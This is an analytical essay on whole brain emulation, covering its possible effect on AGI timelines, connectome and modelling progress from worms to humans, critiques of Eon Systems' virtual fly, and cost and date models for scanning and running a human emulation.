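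Even if Byrnes is right about connectomics, most of the objection to emulation research still holds. A working human emulation has to learn, so building one requires knowing the rules by which the cortex changes with experience, and that is the part of neuroscience he most wants to postpone. He expects researchers to understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI before they could finish an emulation. If complete human connectomes already existed by then, he thinks the two might arrive at almost the same time, and with good secrecy and some luck there might be a few years in which only emulations existed. But emulation could still arrive years later than AGI. Engineers might have to translate a person's memories into a different format to run them efficiently on a chip, or might find that they needed data no connectome contains, whereas AI developers could use artificial substitutes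 for whatever was missing.

### The estimate of about a day

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI exists would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation is in an appendix, and Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the memo's appendices, though its author describes the ideas as entirely their own.

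The calculation multiplies two fractions. F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and F₂ is $100 million divided by one year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Suppose AGI is T years away. Neuroscience supplies F₁ × T years' worth of the remaining progress, and the extra $100 million is F₂ ÷ T of what the field will spend in that time. Multiplying these gives

acceleration = F₁ × F₂ years,

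so the answer does not depend on how far away AGI is.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (F₁) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending (F₂) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The figures for F₁ come mainly from a list of major advances in deep learning, sorted by how much each owed to neuroscience. A generous count over the field's whole history puts neuroscience's share at 20 per cent. The share falls to about 5 per cent for the past 15 years and to almost nothing for the past five. Spending provides a rough check, since relevant neuroscience receives about 2 per cent as much money as AI research. The appendix uses an average of 3 per cent, with zero as the single most likely value.

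The figures for F₂ are less consistent. The calculation assumes that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on relevant neuroscience, but elsewhere the same appendix gives $2–4 billion, and the memo's main text puts all basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion. With F₁ at 3 per cent, these figures give between a quarter of a day and a little over two days for a $100 million programme, a difference that hardly matters.

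A more serious weakness is the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. The essay against emulation research rejects this assumption. Its author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon, whereas an emulation project has to aim at them. If an emulation dollar were ten times as useful to AI developers as the average neuroscience dollar, the central estimate would rise to about eight days.

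An average can also hide a small chance of a large effect. The appendix suggests that AI may be missing a fundamental insight that neuroscience could supply, and gives a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. If the field spends $15 billion in that decade, $100 million is one part in 150, so it has about a 1 in 750 chance of funding the discovery. The expected acceleration is still only two and a half days, but the money would probably have no effect, with a small chance of bringing AI five years sooner.

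The estimate also doesn't cover an effort large enough to change which arrives first. If the same arithmetic held for $10 billion, AGI would arrive two to three months sooner, which is still short compared with a gap of many years. But a programme of that size would be several times the field's present annual budget, and could change what neuroscience discovers as well as how fast.

### After scaling, and under a moratorium

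The objection dates from a time when nobody knew what kind of AI would succeed. The leading systems have since come mostly from larger neural networks, more data and more computing power. Artificial neural networks originally borrowed from biology, but later links are weaker than they look. The memo's appendix cites temporal-difference learning, a method for learning from delayed rewards. Richard Sutton developed it from psychology and mathematics nearly a decade before Wolfram Schultz's 1997 work on dopamine showed something similar in the brain. Convolutional networks, used to recognise images, are the strongest example of neuroscience influencing AI, yet from the start they relied on a biologically implausible form of weight sharing. Better optimisers, cleaner data and most other recent improvements did not draw on neuroscience.

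Byrnes's concern about the cortex rested partly on his expectation in 2023 that language models would plateau before they could radically transform the world, which would leave room for a brain-like design to reach AGI first. He still discussed brain-inspired approaches as perhaps the most plausible route to AGI in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (April 2025). Language models have kept improving, and the longer they do, the less likely AI developers are to need the brain's algorithms to reach superintelligence.

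However, history does not rule out a spillover from emulation research to AI. The essay accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and explains this by how little neuroscientists yet understand about the brain. A project close to a working emulation would have far more to offer. Dismissing the spillover is also hard to reconcile with wanting emulations for safety. If emulated people could do something important that AI cannot, then the brain has abilities that AI lacks, and an emulation project would have put some of those abilities into a computer before it finished.

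One commenter under the essay called the leak largely moot. The commenter argued that without a ban, AI companies will build superintelligence whatever emulation researchers do, and that with a complete ban, they could not use the leaked results. The first point is convincing. On AI's present course, emulation research probably makes little difference to when superintelligence arrives, but emulation also has almost no chance of arriving first.

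The second half assumes a ban that covers every kind of AI research. A more limited moratorium might stop companies from training larger models but leave neuroscience alone. Scaling would then contribute nothing, and neuroscience would supply a larger share of any remaining progress. If that share rose from 3 to 30 per cent (an invented figure), then by the memo's arithmetic, $10 billion of emulation research would bring AI forward by about two years' worth of progress at the slower pace. The estimate is crude, but it shows how a negligible effect could become substantial.

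Limits on computing power might do little to stop AI built this way. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, roughly the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip on AI calculations. Nobody knows how to write software that efficient. If researchers learned how by studying the brain, a rule that restricted only large clusters of chips would not cover that software.

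Theoretical work and small experiments are also hard to police. The commenter who defended connectomics warned that researchers looking for a successor to language models already present their work as safer, and could win over people who supported a moratorium because they feared language models. The essay's author hoped that treaties and professional norms could discourage such work for quite some time, but thought emulation research would undermine those treaties and norms by becoming AI research under another name.

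Supporters of emulation answer that a ban on AGI would be the right time for governments to fund emulation research. Researchers could start with mice and monkeys, check each emulation against the living animal, and stop if something went wrong. These checks would make the emulation safer, but they would not keep someone else from enlarging the emulated cortex and training it for another purpose. A moratorium could prevent this by also restricting research on how the cortex learns, but that would delay emulation too, because a working human emulation requires that knowledge.

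## Laboratory results from worms to mice, and what they show about human emulation

Nobody has yet assembled all the parts of an emulation (a complete connectome, thorough live recordings and a functional model that can learn) for any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten features. No model did well on all of them, and some features were absent from every model.

Most of the figures in the table come from their survey and from an essay that Schons, who co-wrote the survey, later published in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

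| Nervous system | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest live recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half the neurons | Crawling, simple responses |
| Zebrafish larva | About 140,000 | Whole-brain draft | About 80% of the brain | Separate circuits |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, much simplified |
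| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Brain regions |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The worm has by far the fewest, yet researchers have recorded a smaller share of its nervous system than of the zebrafish's.

### The worm and the argument from its failure

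*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of its roughly 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another). They pieced the map together from several worms. Later maps of single animals showed that even genetically identical worms differ in some of their connections.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording how others responded, and measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring map, because neurons also release molecules that act on cells they do not touch. These molecules include neuropeptides, of which the worm's genome encodes more than 300. Zanichelli and colleagues report that biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

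OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, tried to simulate a whole worm from its ion channels up. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of those channels, so the project used values from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the nervous system drove the body without receiving feedback from it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, includes this feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some simple responses to its surroundings. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, but they are not emulations because they simulate the worm's activity without modeling its biology.

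Scientists have had the wiring of a 300-neuron worm for forty years and still cannot emulate it. Critics of brain emulation often argue that emulating a human brain, which has nearly 300 million times as many neurons, therefore looks hopeless.

Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. He says the best recordings capture half the neurons in worms held still and under a third in worms free to move, although Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings of about 150 head neurons in moving animals. Most worm neurons also use graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes common in larger brains. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, so for the first half of those forty years they had no good way to test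 cause and effect across the circuit.

Computing power was never the obstacle to emulating the worm, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The reply therefore explains the worm's case well, but it gives less reason for optimism about people. Human neurons hold still, but most lie too deep for a microscope to reach, and researchers cannot breed people whose neurons glow when active. The worm's history is good evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough for emulation, but it is little evidence about whether a map and thorough recordings together would be, because nobody has had both.

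### Zebrafish

The zebrafish larva offers a fairer test because it is transparent and responds to moving patterns and flashes of light while held still under a microscope. Teams at Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google recorded activity across the brain of a six-day-old larva, then preserved, sliced and imaged the same fish. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, the data set covers about 140,000 neurons and matches each cell's wiring to its activity.

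Google Research calls the fish connectome the first complete one of a vertebrate, while its partner Janelia says the work is "not yet complete". Software has traced the neurons, and a team is spending about 35 person-years correcting the software's mistakes. Other laboratories can request drafts in the meantime if they agree not to submit papers or preprints using the data before December 2027. Independent tests of models built on this connectome are therefore at least a year away.

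An early report from the project's scientists, the Harvard conference abstract *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, describes loops in the hindbrain that may help coordinate movement, and long-range loops that might correspond to those between the thalamus and cortex in mammals. These findings are about anatomy, and nobody has yet used the map to build a working emulation of the fish. Existing zebrafish models cover single abilities, such as holding the eyes steady or swimming along with moving surroundings.

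ZAPBench is a public benchmark that measures how well programs predict the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva. A high score would not by itself show that a program emulates the fish, because a program can learn patterns of activity without data on how the neurons are wired together. It will be more informative to see whether adding that data improves the predictions.

Most large recordings are also too slow to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. They use calcium indicators, proteins that light up when a neuron is active, and sample each neuron between 1 and 30 times a second. Researchers have now recorded tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons using faster indicators that respond directly to voltage, but only for short periods.

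*A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) combines electron microscopy of a second fish, a seven-day-old larva, with fluorescent labels that distinguish neurons that excite their targets from neurons that inhibit them, information largely missing for the first fish. The dataset contains more than 180,000 cell bodies, over 40,000 of them labelled neurons, but it is not a comprehensive map of the brain. Hamilton (2026), in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies*, reported that a leading laboratory was moving from fruit flies to a tiny transparent fish so that it could observe an entire brain at work.

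### The fruit fly, and what Eon announced

FlyWire, an international consortium, published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The same year Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole brain from it. They set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i by a simple rule:

w = k × s × n

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and k is one constant for the entire brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold.

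When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the connectome to the neurons that control feeding, and the patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The researchers also used the model to identify the circuit for grooming the antennae. These results, from such a crude rule, show that wiring carries a good deal of information about function. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent so that it would not interfere with the feeding response, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

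Eon Systems' virtual fly runs on this brain model. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), which announced it, claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The company's technical account, published two days later, does not include that figure or any test against living flies that might have produced it. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Eon Systems used a handful of them and set by hand how strongly each affected movement. The visual system was prominent in the video but had little influence on the virtual fly's behavior.

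The obvious control experiment is to replace the fly's connectome with a random network and see whether the behaviour changes. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, told The Transmitter that a random network might make the fly walk just as well. His laboratory had already built a virtual fly that works without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how an artificial network learned to control its walking and flight by imitating real flies.

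Some of the criticism came from people close to Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the system was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it an "embodied model". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed success criteria, which the field still lacks. Eon demonstrated only that a connectome-based model can run in a loop with a body.

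One gap in Eon's model should now be easier to fill. Andregg explained that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body of the fly used for the brain map. The model therefore left out the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated leg movements, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. In September 2026 an international team published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, including the intact neck connection between them. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of work, even with AI doing much of the tracing.

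Comparing the male with the female also showed that just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain were unique to males or differed between the sexes. These neurons clustered in regions that control behaviour and helped give males and females different responses to the same stimulus, so a brain model could get the other 95 per cent right and still be wrong about courtship.

### Mouse and human tissue

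The largest detailed maps of mammalian brains cover only fragments. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The team had earlier recorded activity in part of the same tissue, so this dataset is the closest mammalian equivalent to the zebrafish data. But many of these neurons exchange signals with cells outside the block, so anyone modelling the block has to invent much of its input.

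Imaging at the level of synapses is still limited to about a cubic millimetre, according to *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. BRAIN CONNECTS, a US National Institutes of Health programme, funds work towards mapping a whole mouse brain.

Other methods record less detail but trace connections over longer distances. In *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits*, Becalick, Blot and colleagues (2026) used rabies viruses, which spread backwards from a neuron to the cells that send it signals. Each virus carried a random genetic barcode, so the researchers could tell which inputs belonged to which neuron. They mapped nearby and distant inputs to hundreds of neurons at once. This could help show where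 a fragment's missing inputs come from, but hundreds of neurons are a small sample of the mouse brain's 70 million.

Researchers have modelled regions of the mouse brain, including a column of visual cortex with about 50,000 neurons. Where the real connections are unknown, modellers generate them from statistical rules, so such a model may resemble typical cortex without matching the cortex of any actual mouse.

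The largest human sample is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, in which researchers had identified about 16,000 neurons and fully checked 104 by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey. Yet in 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The model ran on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at 1/120 of real speed. It covered about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken ten hours to run.

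The wiring was mostly guesswork. The team extrapolated it from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. As a hardware test, the simulation showed that existing machines can keep track of 86 billion very simple neurons, though slowly, because most of the processing time goes to moving data. Running it faster would not make it think like a person, because its connections are wrong.

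### Why a wiring map is not a working brain

Electron microscopy shows the location and size of synapses, but little about the synaptic receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly and quickly a neuron responds. Modellers must infer the missing values. Schons estimates that a fairly simple neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable parameters, so a fly brain of 140,000 neurons would have between 14 million and 1.4 billion. Shiu's model avoided the problem by treating all its neurons as alike, which worked for a few reflexes but cannot be right in general.

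Recordings help to fix the parameters, but often can't settle them alone. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A might be driving B, or a third neuron might be driving both. Models based on either assumption would reproduce the recording equally well, and their predictions would differ only if someone switched A off. Researchers can run such experiments on thousands of pairs of worm neurons, but a mouse has about five million billion ordered pairs, far too many to ever test one by one.

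Recording a whole mammalian brain is also far beyond present methods. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and about 17 trillion in a person. The largest optical recordings take about 20 million a second, which is 700 times too few for the mouse and 860,000 times too few for the person. More investment will narrow the gap, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Imaging dead tissue does not have this problem, because it can be done slowly.

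Most plans for human emulation therefore depend on predicting function from structure. Researchers would study small animals in which they can measure both, learn how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply this to a preserved human brain. Expansion microscopy makes this more plausible. It swells tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it can label particular proteins, which would supply some of the molecular detail that electron microscopy misses.

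The best evidence for the plan comes from the fly's visual system. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of 64 types of visual neuron, wired according to the connectome, and trained its unknown parameters to detect motion. The network's activity matched real recordings across dozens of experiments. This worked partly because researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody can specify the task of a patch of human frontal cortex this way, and working out function from structure remains unsolved for most of the brain.

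### Why learning is so hard to measure

A model that learns also needs the right rules for changing its connections. One well-studied rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is the other way round. A standard version for the first case is

Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δw is the change in strength, Δt is the time between the two spikes, A sets the size of the change and τ sets how close together the spikes must be. A connectome gives at best an estimate of the strength w when the animal died. It does not reveal A or τ, which may vary between kinds of synapse and with the animal's chemical state, and many different rules could have led to the same w.

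To find the rule, researchers would need to measure the same synapses before and after a change and record what the neurons did in between. The methods that can image every synapse in a circuit require dead, sliced tissue, so they can measure each synapse only once. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one gives only indirect evidence, because the two would have differed even without training. Light microscopes can follow a small sample of labelled synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but they miss the rest of the circuit.

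Recordings of living brains are also very short, covering less than a hundredth of the animal's lifespan in every species that Zanichelli and colleagues examined. Most last minutes or hours. They might capture a synaptic change that lasts a few seconds, but would miss the slow growth and pruning of connections that may underlie lasting memories. Most modellers therefore hold connections fixed or include only short-lived changes. No existing model combines an accurate connectome with the full range of plasticity that Zanichelli and colleagues require of even a minimal emulation.

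### From small animals to people

Small animals are most useful for finding out how much detail an emulation needs. With complete data from one zebrafish, researchers could build several models, leaving neuropeptides out of one and simplifying the neurons in another, and test which still predicted the fish's behavior when part of its brain was silenced. If a simple model succeeded, human emulation might need much less data than pessimists expect. If even the most detailed model failed, missing data could not explain the failure as it could for the worm, and researchers would have strong reason to doubt that current methods could ever produce a human emulation.

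Success in a fish would be weaker evidence about people. Mapping methods carry over fairly well between species, because slicing, imaging and tracing work much the same way on any brain, but researchers must often reinvent recording methods for each animal. Rapid progress on connectomes therefore makes a human wiring map look more achievable, but it does not show that anyone will be able to find the functional model to go with it.

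Tests on short-lived animals may also miss errors that would ruin a human emulation. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty learning rule made a connection grow by an extra 0.1 per cent a day. After two weeks, roughly a worm's lifespan, the connection would be 1.4 per cent too strong, and probably nobody would notice. After a year it would be 44 per cent too strong. No test on a worm could therefore confirm that learning rules were accurate enough for an emulation meant to run for years.

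A mouse would be a better guide, because it has a cortex and can remember things for months. A demanding test would be to teach a mouse a maze, then preserve, scan and emulate its brain. If the emulation could navigate the maze without further training, that would show that the scan had captured a memory. Learning a new maze as quickly as a living mouse would show that the model also had the right rules for forming new memories.

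## Models of the cost and date of a human emulation

Forecasters have broken human emulation into parts and estimated each one, because progress in small animals does not translate directly into a date for a human emulation. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) does this with a simulation that draws the unknown quantities at random, calculates the arrival year, and repeats this 100,000 times.

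### Sandberg's four conditions

In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives once there is enough computing power to run a brain in the necessary detail, a project that can afford that power, a scanner that can capture a human brain in that detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

Each run starts with a level of detail from the 2008 roadmap's scale. The draws centre on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, with a spread of about one level either way. The level fixes the computing power required, C. The run then draws a budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely, and a curve, M(t), for how much computing power a dollar buys in year t. Sandberg produced these curves by resampling historical data many times and fitting an S-shape to each sample, so that progress eventually levels off. The hardware is ready in the first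 year in which

M(t) × B ≥ C.

Scanning and neuroscience have much less data behind them. Serious work on brain-scale scanning begins at a random point in the 30 years after 2014. A working scanner follows about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years, a figure Sandberg based on projects such as the sequencing of the human genome. Neuroscience starts in the same year but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody can tell in advance what kind of problem it will turn out to be. The arrival date is the latest of the three:

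T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

In the model's runs where emulation arrives, the median arrival date is 2064. A quarter of these runs finish by 2053 and three quarters by 2080, but only 2.4 per cent finish before 2040. Hardware is the last condition to be met in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

The dates exclude the 20 per cent of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. If those runs are counted as failures, half of all runs succeed only by the early 2070s, several years later. Sandberg also assumed that brains can be emulated, since he saw no way to estimate the chance that they can't.

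The condition that is met last also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, emulations of smaller animals will work first, which will warn people that human emulation is coming. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, by which time computers might be extremely cheap. In some runs, a million dollars bought billions of human emulations from the start, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those runs.

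### How the computing curve moves the date

Sandberg's main results use data on computing power published in 2006. An earlier version of the paper used data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. An appendix to the later version uses a plain exponential curve, which never levels off.

| Computing data and curve | Median arrival, if it arrives | Middle half of successful runs | Runs that never succeed |
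|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| 2001 data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential, no levelling off | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The older data give an earlier median date, partly because many runs that might have finished late never finished, but they also give a lower chance of success. More than half the runs failed, and only about a quarter of all runs had succeeded by 2059, whereas 40 per cent had succeeded by 2064 in the main version.

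Robin Hanson praised the earlier version but objected that its computing costs came close to a permanent floor by about 2040. This left a large chance that growing a mind in a womb would always be cheaper than computing one on a manufactured machine, which Hanson found wildly implausible. He accepted that physics limits computers and that progress could slow, but saw no reason for costs to stop falling while computers were still far more expensive than brains, which are hardly optimised. He added that a budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth.

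This is a good reason to distrust the failure rates of 20 and 51 per cent. But removing the floor does not necessarily make emulation arrive sooner, as the third row of the table shows. An S-shaped curve can follow the faster progress in computing after 2000 and flatten later, whereas a single exponential averages those years with the slower decades before them. A curve that kept the faster pace without flattening would meet the hardware condition early, and the date would then depend on Sandberg's guesses about scanning and neuroscience.

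The world now looks more like that last case. Enough chips already exist to run a fairly detailed model of a human brain if anyone had the data, which Schons considers the main obstacle. Sandberg's model probably also understates how hard scanning is, because it sets no budget for scanning.

### What a mouse map would cost

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical charity Wellcome, set out a plan to map every connection in a mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes running for five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapted the report's figures and estimated that the software to align the images and trace the neurons would cost a further $800 million. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes, would cost $7–21 billion and take about 100,000 person-years. The whole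 project might take 17 years.

Even these sums may be too low. One hundred thousand person-years of proofreading is about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, but Schons reports that a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons also reports that proofreading costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain.

Schons nevertheless thinks a mouse map is now possible in about five years for $100 million, mainly because software could take over most of the proofreading. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces the human work about 80-fold, which would cut Wellcome's 100,000 person-years to 1,250. Another method, from E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which stains reveal as a distinct colour, so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart.

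Payne predicted in December 2024 that E11 Bio's method could make a mouse map 100 times cheaper within five years. That would reduce Wellcome's total to roughly $80–220 million, which is close to Schons's estimate. E11 Bio is Payne's own organisation, and its method had so far mapped only part of a mouse's hippocampus. To stay on schedule, E11 Bio would have to increase the volume it images about tenfold every year.

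### From the mouse to a person

Schons also thinks a complete, convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both estimates assume that someone first succeeds with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, which he expects to take three to eight years and about $100 million. He calls the estimates optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, arriving as late as the 2090s. He expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

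Schons prices the human emulation at tens of billions of dollars, but in the same essay he puts the first human wiring map, which is only one part of the emulation, at about $100 billion. One reason for the difference is that the $100 billion assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation is two decades away. The lower figure therefore depends on large price falls that haven't happened yet. The two figures are compatible within his tenfold margin of error, but only because that margin is so wide.

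The $100 billion could also be too low. Schons reached it by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons, but the cost of imaging depends on volume. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) gives the volume of a mouse brain as about 500 cubic millimetres and that of a human brain as about 1.2 million, which is 2,400 times as much.

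Wellcome's plan of 20 microscopes for five years comes to 100 microscope-years. Multiplying by 2,400 gives 240,000 microscope-years for a human brain, or 24,000 microscopes running for a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a similar figure of about 30,000.

The 2026 memo that estimated how far emulation research would speed up AGI puts scanning a human brain at 190,000 microscope-years. It starts from a four-year scan of a mouse brain by 20 machines, which it describes as already done, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. Wellcome recommended making a complete mouse map a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. The speed in Wellcome's plan is also a projection. Its machines would have to work more than four times as fast as a multi-beam electron microscope that took 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human cortex.

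Expansion microscopy, which images swollen tissue with light microscopes, might need far fewer machines. The table combines the memo's estimates with those of Collins and colleagues.

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Microscopes to finish in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, scaled up from Wellcome's mouse plan | 240,000 | 24,000 |
| Electron microscopy, fastest system in Collins and colleagues | 333,000 | 33,000 |
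| Expansion microscopy, at the speed of a small test | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, with much faster optics | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Expansion microscopy, best combination in Collins and colleagues | 11,400 | 1,100 |

Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million worth of microscopes would take 1,667 years to scan a human brain by electron microscopy and 34 years by expansion microscopy. To finish in ten years, the electron microscopes would cost about $17 billion and the light microscopes used for expansion about $340 million, counting only their purchase price. If Wellcome's entire imaging budget for the mouse brain were scaled up by brain volume, a human scan would cost $480–720 billion.

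Neither of the low figures for expansion microscopy is based on a working system. The memo's figure of 16,000 microscope-years uses the speed of ExA-SPIM, a fast microscope built at the Allen Institute. According to the memo, ExA-SPIM's resolution is too coarse for wiring maps, but its estimate assumes that better tissue preparation would make up for this. Collins and colleagues found that even if tissue were expanded to 24 times its normal width, ExA-SPIM could resolve details only down to about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres. Their target is about 13 by 13 by 46, which would require roughly 77-fold expansion. Their own best case uses a different microscope, which has imaged part of a mouse brain at 2-fold expansion, and they assume it would work equally well at 4.5-fold. Researchers also don't yet have a reliable way to cut expanded tissue into blocks without losing connections at the edges.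 Collins and colleagues think mapping a human brain this way might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, but they call that highly uncertain.

Proofreading is a greater obstacle for a human brain than for a mouse brain. Reviewers of the human cortex sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years. Cutting the time per neuron 80-fold would make proofreading a mouse brain manageable, but a human brain would still take nearly two million person-years. Mapping a human brain therefore requires software whose output hardly ever needs correcting.

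Storage estimates vary just as widely. Payne writes that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, while Collins and colleagues estimate that disks to store coarser images would cost less than $1 million. They estimate $2.3 billion for a human brain. At the finer resolution that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, storing a human brain on the same kind of disks would cost $22–31 billion. Compressing the images as they come off the microscope could reduce this about a hundredfold, so storage costs are unlikely to determine whether the project is possible.

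### The cost of finding the learning rules

An emulation needs a functional model as well as a wiring map, and the model's cost is even less certain. The memo considers growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them in a known way, preserving them after a set time and measuring how their molecules have changed. Each measurement would cost roughly $30–100 and destroy the sample, so following a change over time would require many matched samples.

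Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. A million would cost about $100 million, a small fraction of the price of a scan. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, and ten billion might cost up to $1 trillion. Neuroscientists worked out the timing rule for one type of synapse from around a hundred recordings, but the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. If each type follows its own fixed rule, a million measurements might be enough, but their learning may also depend on sleep, hormones and which other cells are nearby.

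More funding would buy more dishes of neurons, but the neurons would still take one to three months to mature, and researchers would need the results of one batch to plan the next.

### Running one emulation

One human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, according to the memo's estimate. Renting 20,000 of them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

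The limit is memory. The simplest kind of program would update each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, and moving that much data would tie up 400,000 to a million chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all of those updates would change nothing. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would do the same work with perhaps a tenth to a fiftieth of the effort. It would still have to store the state of every synapse, including the record of recent activity that learning requires. At about 20 bytes per synapse and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, that takes

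170 trillion × 20 bytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 42,000 chips.

This is roughly the top of the memo's range. The central figure of 20,000 assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Chips with more memory would also reduce the number needed. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one with 288 gigabytes, and about 12,000 of those could hold the same brain with all its synapses.

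The top speed, about five times that of a human, has a different cause. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. With 20,000 chips, each would spend about 11 microseconds on calculations for its 4.3 million neurons, leaving 9 to exchange signals with the others. At ten times human speed, a step would last 10 microseconds, less than the calculations alone require. Adding chips would shorten the calculations, but the time signals take to cross the network would still rule out a hundred times human speed or more. These estimates assume software far more efficient than that of the Fudan University simulation.

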